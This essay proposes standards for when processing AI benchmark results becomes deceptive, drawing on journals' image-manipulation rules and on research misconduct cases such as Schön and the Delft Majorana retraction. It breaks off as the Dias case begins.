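# Acceptable processing and deceptive alteration in the reporting of AI evaluations

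## How an evaluation result is made and where it can be changed

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system, made up of tasks, the settings under which the system attempts them, and a method of grading the output. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of the model's benchmark scores beside those of older models and competitors, often with samples of the model's work. Buyers use these tables to help choose products. Governments and outside researchers rely on similar results to judge what a model can do and what harm it might cause.

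The raw record behind each published score consists of the unedited prompts, outputs, grades and settings of every attempt, including the failed and discarded ones. Processing means any step between that record and what the company publishes, and the term does not imply wrongdoing. Deceptive alteration is processing that leads a reader to a conclusion the raw record does not support, whether or not anyone intended it. Scientific journals have long had to draw a similar line for adjusted images, but the rules for AI scores are much newer. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

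In a hypothetical case, a lab has a new model and a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Each task requires the model to fix a software bug, and automatic tests check the fix. The lab runs the model on all 500 tasks five times, averages the results and prints "70.0%" in its launch table.

### Tasks, model and harness

The lab's choice of tasks affects the score. If the 500 tasks have been public for a year, they or their answers may have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a contaminated system may score higher than it would on unseen tasks. The lab has to deal with this when it chooses the tasks, because no later calculation can reliably remove the advantage.

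The lab must then decide which model it is testing. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for approved users and had some safeguards lifted. Versions like these, which differ in training, settings or safeguards, are called model variants. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, for instance about cybersecurity, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. On Terminal-Bench, a test of technical work at a computer's command line, 20.9% of Fable's attempts switched to the older model partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's technical documentation. Fable's score on that test therefore measures the combined work of two models.

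Anthropic's launch table, which The Decoder reproduced in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, has asterisks where Fable scored slightly below Mythos because of the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reported that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. The question is still relevant because the current models, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), again share one underlying model.

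The model also needs a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools, time and attempts. The choice of harness can change a score greatly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness that the researchers wrote and 34.9% in another harness, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore led by 32 points in the minimal harness and by half a point in R2E-Gym, and a launch table could have reported either comparison using only accurate numbers.

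Labs have good reason to adjust a harness, since a score from a prompt that confuses the model is a poor measure of its ability. But they should make these adjustments using tasks other than the ones they report. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep the two sets separate, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A prompt chosen because it raised the score on one set of tasks may not raise the score on another.

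### Runs, crashes and grades

A run is one pass of a model through a task or a whole benchmark. Identical runs can give different results, because models usually pick their words partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve combinations of model, harness and randomness setting ten times. Within each combination, the lowest and highest runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs still differed when the randomness setting was zero.

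Their models were weaker than today's leading ones, and the spread between repeated runs depends on the model. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build web applications, repeated its tests three times and found a standard deviation of 0.004 in Fable 5's grade, against about 0.025 for two other Anthropic models. Those two finished 0.001 apart, which is too small a gap to show which is better.

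The number of runs needed depends on the claim. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about nine runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task. The invented lab's five runs meet that minimum but are too few to establish a one-point improvement.

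During the first run, a server fails and cuts off ten attempts. The model has solved 336 tasks in the other attempts, and the lab must decide how to treat the lost ones. If it counts them as failures, the score is 336 out of 500, or 67.2%. If it drops them, the score is 336 out of 490, or 68.6%. The lab repeats them instead, six succeed, and the score is 342 out of 500, or 68.4%. The cause of a lost attempt isn't always obvious. If an attempt runs out of memory, the server may have been badly configured, or the model may have written a wasteful program.

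A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, then marks each answer right or wrong. Graders make mistakes, some of them severe. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. The grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the fixes and how much from the new harness, so readers can't tell how wrong the original grades were, but the uncorrected 42% alone would have given them a poor idea of what the model could do.

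### From 2,500 grades to one figure

The lab now has five run scores: 68.4%, 70.6%, 69.2%, 71.4% and 70.4%. Suppose that the model always solves 300 of the tasks, never solves 100, and solves the other 100 about half the time. This is a simplification, but real results cluster in this way. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not in others.

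Suppose also that ten of the 100 unsolved tasks are broken because no correct repair could pass their tests. An evaluator can then calculate several different figures from the same grades.

| What the lab prints | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all five runs | about 61% |
| Average of the five runs | 70.0% |
| Average, without the ten broken tasks | 71.4% |
| Best run, without the ten broken tasks | 72.9% |
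| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | about 79% |

The figures at the top and bottom of the table are both useful. Someone who wants an agent to deal with customers needs it to succeed every time, while a programmer who can test five proposed repairs needs only one that works. The best run's score has no such use, and a reader could easily mistake it for the average.

The 70.0% also has a margin of uncertainty. The 500 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that somebody might have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how far a score typically strays, through such chance, from the value that an endless supply of tasks would give. For a single run with right-or-wrong grades, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n the number of tasks. With a score of 70%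 on 500 tasks:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2.05 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 66% to 74%.

Running each task five times lowers the standard error only a little, because five attempts at one task are not five independent tasks. Putting 2,500 into the formula would therefore give too low a figure, 0.9 points. Miller recommends averaging the grades for each task and measuring the spread across the 500 averages. In the invented case, differences between tasks contribute a variance of 0.16. Chance within tasks adds 0.05, which averaging over five runs reduces to 0.01. The standard error is therefore √(0.17/500), or about 1.8 points. Even a thousand runs per task would hardly lower it.

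The lab could also print a smaller number, the standard error that covers only how much the average would move if the lab repeated the test on these same 500 tasks. That is √(0.01/500), or about 0.45 points. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "±" can't tell which one the lab means.

The next column might show a rival at 67.0%. Labs often copy such figures. Digital Applied reports that, for Fable 5's launch, Anthropic took its competitors' scores from their own publications and did not rerun the tests. If the rival's standard error is also 1.8 points, the standard error of the three-point difference is about 2.6, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +8. Comparing the two models task by task would narrow the interval, since models tend to fail the same tasks, but with a moderate correlation of 0.5 between their scores it would still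 include zero. The lab would also need the rival's grade for each task, which a copied percentage does not contain. The interval leaves out any effect of the different harnesses.

Display is the last stage at which the result can change. The lab chooses the number of decimal places, the chart axis, the label and what goes into a footnote. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison that reported one system's lead to three decimal places, as 0.054, based on a single run in which one task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Unintentional errors can also enter at this stage, and a wrong label can mislead a reader as much as a wrong score. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures two days after publishing the technical documentation for Fable 5.

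### Why publishing the raw data is not enough

If labs had to publish everything and leave the processing to readers, the volume of text would be an obstacle. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 attempts came to 25.58 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At that average, the invented lab's 2,500 attempts would come to more than a billion tokens. A reader would need software to search them, probably another AI model, and whoever set up that software would also have to make processing decisions.

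Publishing a test's tasks and answers can also spoil it, because they can end up in training data. NAAIMES therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. It also asks evaluators to label each log with its purpose and settings, because a complete record includes trial runs meant only to find bugs. Without those labels, an outsider could mistake a debugging run for a bad result that the lab had hidden.

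So somebody has to process the record, and the lab will usually do it first. Without the raw record, nobody can check what the lab did.

### Questionable practice and fraud

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez, Kupper and colleagues, 2024) lists more than forty ways an evaluation can go wrong, in three main groups. Contamination occurs when test material leaks into a model's training or prompts. Cherrypicking means making choices that favour the result the researcher wants, such as tuning one's own model carefully and its rivals very little. Misreporting means making misleading statements about what the researcher did or found. The paper separately covers practices that make work hard to reproduce, such as withholding details another team would need. Long tasks with elaborate harnesses have since become far more common, and they have more points at which these problems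 can occur.

They define questionable practices as bad ones that fall short of outright research fraud. If the hypothetical lab made up its 70.0%, that would be fraud. If it tried six harnesses and reported only the best without mentioning the others, every number in its table would still be genuine. The distinction matters when an institution decides on a punishment, because an accusation of fraud requires evidence about what somebody knew and intended. It helps a buyer much less, because the buyer ends up with the same mistaken belief in either case and can rarely find out what the lab intended.

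A test for published results therefore has to start with the conclusion a reader draws from them. For example, a reader who sees 70.0% beside 67.0% concludes that the new model is better at repairing software. The test is whether someone who saw the raw record would draw the same conclusion.

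## What journals allow and forbid when authors adjust images

Biology journals have applied a similar test to images for more than twenty years. The *Journal of Cell Biology* began to accept electronic manuscripts in December 2001, and its managing editor, Mike Rossner, soon noticed that reviewers were printing the files and judging the figures on paper, where many alterations did not show. Rossner (2002) announced in *Figure manipulation* that image specialists would inspect the figures in accepted manuscripts, and that the journal would ask for the original data if the specialists had any concerns.

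The journal also wrote rules for authors, and in 2004 it published a guide with examples of violations, mocked up in Photoshop and based on real cases. Many other journals have since adopted the rules. The publisher Elsevier, for instance, repeats the central one almost word for word in *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation*.

### What a gel or blot shows

Most of the guide's examples are pictures of gels and blots. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a drug makes cells produce more of a certain protein. She puts material from treated and untreated cells into separate slots at one end of a slab of gel, and an electric current pulls the molecules through it. Each sample runs down its own lane. Small molecules travel further than large ones, so molecules of the same size collect in a band across the lane.

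For a western blot, she then transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein she is looking for, which shows up as a dark band. The band's position indicates the protein's size, and its darkness roughly indicates how much there is. A dark band in the "drug" lane beside a faint one in the "no drug" lane suggests the drug worked. It could also mean she put more material into the "drug" lane, so the picture usually includes a loading control, a protein that should be present in equal amounts in both lanes.

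Real blots also have smears, grey backgrounds and unexpected faint bands. An author who tidies them up can't always tell whether this removes dirt or evidence.

### The journal's rules

The central rule is that authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature within an image. In one of the 2004 examples, an author deletes a band from the third lane of a blot, which the guide calls a misrepresentation even if the author believes the band is irrelevant background. In another, an author copies a band from the second lane into the third. This is also a misrepresentation, even if the author loaded the wrong sample by mistake and is certain that the right one contains the protein. The image has to show what happened on that gel, regardless of what the author knows from other experiments.

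Authors may adjust brightness and contrast if they do so across the whole image and lose no information. The guide shows one blot at three levels of contrast, with each increase applied to the whole image. The first increase is acceptable because every band remains visible, but the second is not, because several bands disappear. The Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development's *Appropriate Image Processing*, a booklet for researchers, still uses this example.

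Authors who combine pieces from different places in one image must show where the pieces meet. They may cut a lane out of a gel picture and close the gap, but must leave a thin line at the join. The guide's microscope example combines cells from several fields of view as if they came from one, which would have been acceptable with thin lines between the pieces. A line is not enough when authors want to compare amounts of protein on two different gels. According to the guide, they should run all the samples again on one gel.

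Authors must also disclose nonlinear adjustments. A linear adjustment changes every pixel by the same formula, while a nonlinear one, such as a change to the "gamma" setting, may brighten the dark parts of a picture much more than the light parts. This can reveal a faint structure, but it changes the ratios of brightness between parts of the picture. According to the Japanese agency's booklet, a band twice as bright as its neighbour normally suggests about twice as much protein, but after a nonlinear change it no longer does. Experts have disagreed about how much authors need to disclose about these adjustments. In 2003 the Microscopy Society of America held that authors did not generally have to report gamma correction.

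Finally, authors must keep their originals. The Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct*, a guide for journal editors, lists among the publisher's basic rules that a journal may revoke its acceptance of a paper if the author can't produce the original data on request.

### Two grades of manipulation

The Council describes the two grades of violation used by Rockefeller University Press, which publishes the *Journal of Cell Biology*. Inappropriate manipulation breaks the rules but does not affect the interpretation of the data. An example is raising the contrast of a gel until the background disappears and a reader can't tell how much of the gel the picture shows. Fraudulent manipulation does affect the interpretation. For example, an author might delete a band from a negative control, a sample in which nothing should appear, to hide that the control had failed. The Council's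 definition of "fraudulent" concerns what happened to the data and leaves out the legal criterion of intent.

The journal's early inspections found many more breaches of its guidelines than cases of fraud. *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006) reports that 25% of the manuscripts the journal had accepted since 2002 contained at least one illustration that broke its guidelines. Ira Mellman, the journal's editor, put fraud at 1%. The Biologist's *Focus on* (2018) reports a similar rate over a longer period: Rossner found signs of serious fraud in almost exactly 1% of papers from 2002 to 2013.

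A second journal later found a similar pattern. Williams, Casadevall and Jackson (2019), in *Figure errors, sloppy science, and fraud*, describe checks on 200 papers that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* was close to accepting. They found problems with images in 55 papers (27.5%). They considered 49 of these cases minor, such as a panel apparently pasted twice by accident, and four moderate. The journal rejected the other two papers (1% of the total). The 27.5% is not quite comparable with the older 25%, because Williams and colleagues counted blots separately and found problems with them in 21% of papers. But in both journals careless or cosmetic changes were far more common than changes that destroyed confidence in the data, and peer reviewers had missed most of the problems Williams and colleagues found.

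The 2004 guide nevertheless called every violation misconduct, including harmless ones. One of its examples of misconduct is dimming a single band to make a series look more regular, even though the guide says this may not change the overall interpretation.

Later guidance treats most violations as mistakes to correct. The Council still calls both inappropriate and fraudulent manipulation "misconduct", but it tells editors to ask for a more accurate figure when the manipulation is only inappropriate. It notes that the vast majority of suspected cases are not fraudulent. Rockefeller University Press' *Editorial Policies* now states that editors can resolve many problems and publish the paper, but may revoke acceptance when the processing obscures or changes the conclusions.

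Journals can still retract a paper over an image change that left the science intact. *Molecular Immunology* retracted a 2008 paper by Donev, Sivasankar and colleagues because three of its figures contained unmarked splices. According to the 2014 retraction notice, there was no reason to doubt the underlying science.

### Three levels, and a dispute over what matters

STM, a trade association of scientific publishers, issued a three-level classification of image alterations in December 2021, and its *Image Integrity* page still lists that version. Pesquisa FAPESP's *War on Photoshop* describes the levels in the September 2021 draft. Level 1 covers small changes that do not influence the conclusions, such as a contrast adjustment to highlight a finding. Editors can accept a corrected image if the authors did not act in bad faith. Level 2 covers significant changes to critical features, such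 as repositioning the bands of a blot, and editors should notify the authors' institution. Level 3 covers papers with several images that were evidently doctored on purpose. Editors should reject these papers unless the authors have an excellent explanation.

Elsevier's page lists the criteria for assigning a level: how severe the alteration is, whether there is evidence of error or of intent, and how much the images affect the main conclusions. These criteria can conflict. Science Editor's *Recommendations for Handling Image Integrity Issues* (2022) reports that Sowmya Swaminathan, of the group that drafted the levels, told a meeting that the effect on the research matters more than intent. Editors should ask, in the report's words, "Does the article's claim stand?"

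In *Comments on STM "Recommendations for handling image integrity issues"*, Rossner (2021), who had left the journal by then, objected to several parts of the draft. He argued that institutions should judge intent, because an editor only has to decide whether to publish, correct or retract. He also disagreed with letting editors ignore minor issues that don't affect a paper's main conclusions, because he thought doubt about any piece of data is important to readers.

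His point about minor issues applies especially to AI evaluations. A launch table may have fifteen rows under the claim that a model is the best yet. That claim could still be true if the row for legal work were wrong, but a law firm that bought the model because of that row would have been misled. Each number should therefore be judged separately, by the conclusion a reader would draw from it.

Editors also disagree about which alterations belong at which level. The Council gives removing a gel's background as its example of a merely inappropriate change. A summary table from the University of Iowa (2024) lists a similar change at Level II, which triggers a formal investigation.

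The University of Iowa table puts splices of comparable data at Level I, whereas EMBO (2019), which publishes five journals, called unmarked splices "beautification", its term for Level 2 cases. The name of an operation is therefore a poor guide to its seriousness, and an editor also has to know how the operation changed the data and whether the author disclosed it.

### What has tightened

Publishers check far more than they did in 2002, and their rules have become stricter. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes a move from trust and occasional intervention to the screening of millions of submissions. In 2002 Rossner let authors put non-adjacent lanes from a gel side by side without a line between them. The 2004 guide required the line. By January 2025, according to the Japanese agency's booklet, the *Journal of Cell Biology* also asked authors for the complete, unprocessed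 image of every gel and blot, with a box showing where they had cropped it.

Rules about the background have also become stricter. The 2004 guide said that an author could remove it entirely and remain "technically within the guidelines", although this ought to make editors suspicious. Rockefeller University Press now forbids authors to erase or misrepresent the background. It also requires them to state and justify any reuse of an image, including control data, and its *Journal of Cell Biology* no longer lets them cite "data not shown". Springer's *Digital image integrity* tells authors to apply adjustments uniformly to the whole panel, including controls, and to avoid cloning and healing tools.

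In 2004 authors had to use the figure legend, the text directly under the picture, to disclose nonlinear changes to an image. Now they may disclose them in the methods section instead.

Publishers and journals also restrict the use of AI tools. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* generally bars images made with generative AI, with limited exceptions, and cites unresolved legal issues and publication ethics. For AI tools that only enhance or combine existing images, the publisher asks authors to disclose the use in the caption and decides case by case, according to Enago's *Nature AI Guidelines*. The medical journal *JAMA* discourages AI-created images unless they are part of the research itself, the Japanese agency reports. The *Journal of Cell Biology* requires authors to document AI-generated content and follow its ordinary rules on manipulation.

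### From pictures to scores

Each of the journal's rules has a counterpart for evaluation results.

| Rule for images | Question about a score |
|---|---|
| Change no specific feature | Did anyone change, drop or add an individual result because of how it came out? |
| Adjust the whole image and lose no information | Did the lab treat every task, run and model alike, and can readers still see the weaknesses? |
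| Mark the joins | Does the table show which results come from a different harness, date, model variant or publisher? |
| Disclose nonlinear changes | Does the label name the statistic, if the choice changes the gaps between models? |
| Produce the originals | Can the lab produce the raw record behind the number? |

The second question has two parts because a lab can treat all models alike and still hide something. Suppose two models attempt 500 tasks. The slow model runs out of time on 40 and solves 345 of the other 460, for a score of 69%. The fast model solves 345 of the same 460 and 20 of the remaining 40, for a score of 73%. If the lab drops every task on which any model ran out of time, both score 75%. The lab has applied one rule to both models, but the rule hides the slow model's main weakness, much as over-adjusting a blot hides the faint bands.

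In an AI evaluation, rival models are like the control lanes in a gel image. If a lab gives only its own model a longer time limit, that is like brightening one lane. Copying a rival's score from another company's publication is like inserting a lane from another gel. The asterisks in Anthropic's launch table served the same purpose as a dividing line between spliced lanes, by showing readers which scores included answers from an older model in place of Claude Fable 5's.

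In AI evaluations, the counterpart of a gamma change is a statistic that widens or narrows the gaps between models. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any task and another has a 70% chance, with every attempt independent. Their average scores differ by 20 points. If the lab gives each model five attempts and counts a task as solved when at least one succeeds, the scores are 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% and 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%, and the gap shrinks to about three points. If the lab requires all five to succeed, the scores are 0.5⁵ = 3.1% and 0.7⁵ = 16.8%, so the better model's score is more than five times the other's. All three comparisons are correct, so the lab has to state in the label which one it used.

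The restrictions on generated images also have a parallel in AI evaluation. The Biologist warns that enlarging a picture can make the computer create pixels, and therefore data, that were not in the original. A lab would do something similar if it lost ten attempts in a server crash and filled the gaps with estimates based on similar tasks. The estimates might be good, but readers would mistake them for test results unless the lab marked them.

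### Three categories for evaluation results

The image rules suggest a three-way scheme for deciding what a lab may do to a result and what it must tell the reader. The scheme is a proposal that no lab is required to follow.

A step is **acceptable without notice** if it treats all results alike and a reader who knew about it would draw the same conclusion from the number. Examples are printing 70.04% as 70.0% and merging the log files of five runs before counting the grades. These correspond to modest cropping or a mild change of contrast in an image. The lab should still record such steps, since the Council of Science Editors recommends that authors report even acceptable manipulations, but it can do so in the technical documentation.

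A step is **acceptable if disclosed beside the number** when it is reasonable but a reader who did not know about it could misunderstand the result. For example, if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, a reader may mistake the score for the average. The disclosure has to be in the same table, caption or sentence as the score, because people copy launch tables into articles and presentations without the documentation. This follows the journal's stricter 2004 rule rather than the later version, which lets authors put the disclosure in the methods section.

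Some steps are **unacceptable** because they mislead even with a note, or because they leave no genuine result to report. Examples include inventing a grade and changing a grade only because it lowered the score. Ranking two models that attempted different tasks is usually unacceptable too, because readers could not tell which model was better even if a footnote disclosed the difference, just as a line between two gels does not make their bands comparable. A step that needs a note is also unacceptable if the lab omits the note.

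The seriousness of a violation depends on how it affects readers' conclusions. If a lab forgets a note that would not have changed anyone's conclusion, it has made the equivalent of an inappropriate manipulation and should correct the table. If the missing note leads readers to a conclusion that the raw record does not support, the result is deceptive, even if the omission was accidental.

One objection to the scheme is that a lab could comply with it by putting thirty footnotes under a table, hiding the one that mattered. Restricting notes to steps that could change a conclusion helps, but the lab is the first to decide which steps those are, and it has an interest in the answer. Outsiders can check that decision only if they can recalculate the score without the step in question, so the scheme depends heavily on access to the raw record.

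### Where the comparison with images breaks down

An editor who doubts a published image of a blot can compare it with the file the scanner saved. A score of 70.0% has no such original, because the hypothetical lab's record holds 2,500 grades and somebody has to choose a formula to turn them into a percentage. Anyone checking the score therefore has to ask which conclusions the record supports, rather than whether the score is faithful to an original.

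The record also depends partly on chance, and a second set of runs would give different grades. Blots vary between repeats too, but an author who publishes a blot claims to show a particular gel, while a lab that publishes a score of 70.0% claims to describe how its model generally performs. The lab can report its record perfectly and still be wrong about the model's general performance. Transcripts of a model's output are closer to blots, because an editor could compare each published version with its original.

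A more serious gap is that the 2004 guide covers only changes to existing images. It condemns selective data collection, presenting a very unusual result as typical, and hiding negative results, but expressly leaves them outside its scope. An unaltered image of the only gel in ten that worked would pass every rule on altering images, as would a genuine score from the best of six harnesses. The later ban on "data not shown" stops authors from relying on results that readers can't see, but it doesn't require them to report results they would rather leave out.

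Williams and colleagues flagged 28.5% of papers for statistical problems, slightly more than they flagged for images, which suggests how much image rules can miss. The most common problem was failing to account for multiple comparisons. If someone makes 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A lab that tries many prompts or harnesses and reports the best result runs a similar risk, and inspecting that result would not reveal it.

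The ban on changing individual features can also be too strict for scores. If a lab discovers that its grader has marked correct answers wrong, as Anthropic did on CORE-Bench, leaving the grades alone means publishing a known error. A biologist must leave a suspicious smear in place because it may be real, but a grade can be shown to be wrong. Evaluators therefore need a way to correct grades that prevents them from fixing only the errors that hurt their model.

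Altering an image also often leaves detectable traces. The clone stamp produces repeating patterns, and a pasted band may have a visible edge under high contrast. The journal could therefore inspect its accepted papers for these signs and arrive at 25%. A printed percentage has no such traces, so a similar estimate for AI launch tables would require the raw records.

Even within science, rules from one discipline can be hard to apply in another. Science Editor reports that Catriona Fennell of Elsevier, who worked on STM's recommendations, said it was hard to find solutions that suit every discipline. The image rules are most useful to evaluators when they alter, join or label results. Evaluators can use statistics to estimate how many runs a claim needs. The closest precedents for leaving out a run, discarding a task or correcting a grade are misconduct cases in which investigators had to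 decide whether a scientist had a good reason for dropping or changing data.

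## What misconduct cases show about selecting and correcting data

The image rules do not cover selective data collection, but the US government's definition of research misconduct does. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which applies to biomedical and behavioural research with federal health funding, defines falsification to include "changing or omitting data or results" so that the research record does not accurately represent the research. A scientist can therefore falsify research by leaving out data, even if the remaining data are unaltered. The research record includes raw data, processed data, journal articles and online content.

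Institutions must apply the rule to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. Mohseni (2026), in *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct*, calls the rule the first major update since 2005.

Leaving data out is not always misconduct. To find misconduct, an institution must show that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not). Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. HHS had planned to define "honest error" but dropped the definition after commenters said it did not make the rule clearer.

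Under the rule, people act recklessly when they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An engineer at an AI lab who knows that a script sometimes deletes failed runs, and publishes a score without checking, would probably be reckless by this definition. If the engineer didn't know the script did this, publishing the score would be an honest error. A careless engineer who should have known, but didn't, would also fall outside the definition.

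Investigators can disagree about whether researchers were reckless even when they agree about the data. The inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reviewed a case in which a university had found that three researchers published conclusions their data did not support (NSF OIG, 2021). The university called this falsification but decided that the person mainly responsible had not been reckless. The inspector general concluded that all three had been reckless.

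The rule would not normally apply to a private company testing its own AI model, because it covers only institutions that apply for or receive Public Health Service support. A company could still choose to follow it. When Bell Labs, a private laboratory, investigated one of its physicists in 2002, its committee used the federal policy of the time as a guide, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs convenes committee to investigate questions of scientific misconduct*. The requirement about accepted practices would be harder to apply to AI evaluation, which has few settled practices, and a lab that reported results only from its best harness could answer that its competitors do the same.

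### Schön's replaced curves

The Bell Labs physicist, Jan Hendrik Schön, had reported that organic materials could act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other groups could not reproduce the results. In 2002 physicists noticed that graphs in different papers looked suspiciously alike, though they supposedly showed data from different materials.

Beasley, Datta and colleagues examined 24 allegations in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (2002). They could not check the graphs against the original measurements because Schön had deleted almost all the raw files, reportedly for lack of memory on his old computer. The devices he had measured were also gone. The committee instead used processed data left in electronic drafts of the papers.

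These were enough to show that some of the curves could not be real. One paper claimed that a plastic called polythiophene became a superconductor, and showed how its resistance changed with temperature under four conditions. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), the committee divided one of these curves by 3.96 and got another, except at a single point. Separate measurements would have had different random errors, so they would not have matched this closely. Schön accepted that the data were invalid but could not explain how this had happened.

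In a paper on carbon-60, a molecule made of 60 carbon atoms, he replaced part of the measured data with values from a formula. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the committee. The graph presented the points as measurements, so readers could not know that some came from a formula.

In his defence, Schön said he had observed the effects and had substituted curves only to show them more convincingly. He said his use of a whole data set for the wrong material could have been an honest mistake, and that he had never wanted to mislead anyone.

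The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. Six others were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to a publication. The committee said the repeated use of the wrong data sets showed at least reckless disregard for the data. It called substituting curves completely unacceptable, whether or not Schön had seen the effect. Bell Labs fired him immediately.

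The committee could not determine whether any of the effects were real, because it had no original data, devices or witnesses. It based its verdict on what the graphs were presented as showing.

### The Delft Majorana paper

Selecting from genuine measurements can mislead readers as badly as Schön's invented data did. In 2018 a group at Delft University of Technology reported in *Nature* that it had found a long-sought sign of Majoranas, electronic states that Microsoft hoped to use in quantum computers. According to theory, an electron in a very thin wire could split into two Majoranas, one at each end. The wire's conductance at zero voltage would then equal 2e²/h, where e is the charge of an electron and h is Planck's constant. It would also stay at that value when the researchers slightly changed the magnetic field or the voltages on two control electrodes, so a graph of the conductance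 would show a plateau.

Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, two former members of the group, found inconsistencies between the published figures and the raw data. TU Delft then asked four outside physicists for advice. In their report, *Nature paper “Quantized Majorana conductance”*, Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues compared each graph with the unpublished measurements and found several kinds of data selection.

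- **Choosing one scan.** The group had five scans from the same period in which the conductance reached the target as the magnetic field rose. In four of them it climbed to a single peak and fell. In the fifth it dipped and then returned to the target, probably because a stray charge near the wire had moved and reset the device. The paper showed the fifth, which looked most like a plateau, and did not mention the others.
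- **Cutting out a section.** On a graph of one control voltage, the authors removed about 0.03 volts of data and closed the gap without marking the join.
- **Stopping early.** A graph of the other control voltage ended where the conductance crossed the target. The omitted part of the curve rose to 1.7 times the target.
- **Keeping the points that fit.** To show that the conductance stayed at the target, the authors plotted only points that were within a few percent of it.

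The last of these would have produced a flat line from almost any data that crossed the target. An AI lab would do something similar if it tried twenty prompts, kept only the scores close to 70%, and presented them as evidence that the score did not depend on the prompt.

The unmarked cut did less damage. The authors called their failure to describe it an error of judgement but said it did not significantly affect the interpretation, and the experts agreed. It is therefore similar to the "inappropriate" grade of image manipulation. The charge movements the authors left in the same graph were more misleading because they made the plateau look about twice as wide.

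The authors told the experts that they had naturally chosen their best data and had hidden nothing on purpose. They said they would have included the complications in a full-length paper, but *Nature* did not give them the space. The corresponding author, Leo Kouwenhoven, compared the work to a moon shot, where a team that reaches the moon once has shown that it can get there. The first author, Hao Zhang, said one graph ended where it did because the device had changed at that point and the group wanted to show data from stable conditions.

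The moon-shot argument has some force, because theory did not predict that every wire would work, so a failure in one device would not refute a success in another. But the argument assumes that the group could recognise a success. The experts pointed out that the group had adjusted its device until the conductance reached the target and only then taken detailed scans, so it could hardly have found a plateau at any other value. The group later discovered that it had miscalibrated its measurements, and its best plateau was really at 1.1 times the target. The experts thought the group was unlikely to have selected that plateau if the calibration had been correct.

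The experts found no fabrication. They concluded that the data did not support the claim of a robust plateau, and that the group could have seen this before publication. They said intentional selection of this kind would have been a serious offence, but found no evidence of intent. They thought it most plausible that the authors had been caught up in their excitement and "fooled themselves".

The authors retracted the paper in March 2021. QuTech's *Retraction Nature article Quantized Majorana conductance* (2021), from the Delft institute where the group worked, reports that they had re-examined their measurements and found that their main conclusion was not adequately supported. In the retraction notice, which Physics World quotes, they apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour". TU Delft's *Negligence in Nature article on quantized Majorana conductance* (2022) gives the university board's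 judgement that Zhang and Kouwenhoven had been partly negligent and partly "culpably negligent", but had not violated scientific integrity.

### Dias's background subtraction

In October 2020 a team led by Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and Ashkan Salamat of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, claimed in *Nature* to have made the first room-temperature superconductor. The material, a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen, had to be under enormous pressure. Part of the evidence was that its magnetic susceptibility, or response to a magnetic field, dropped sharply as it cooled.

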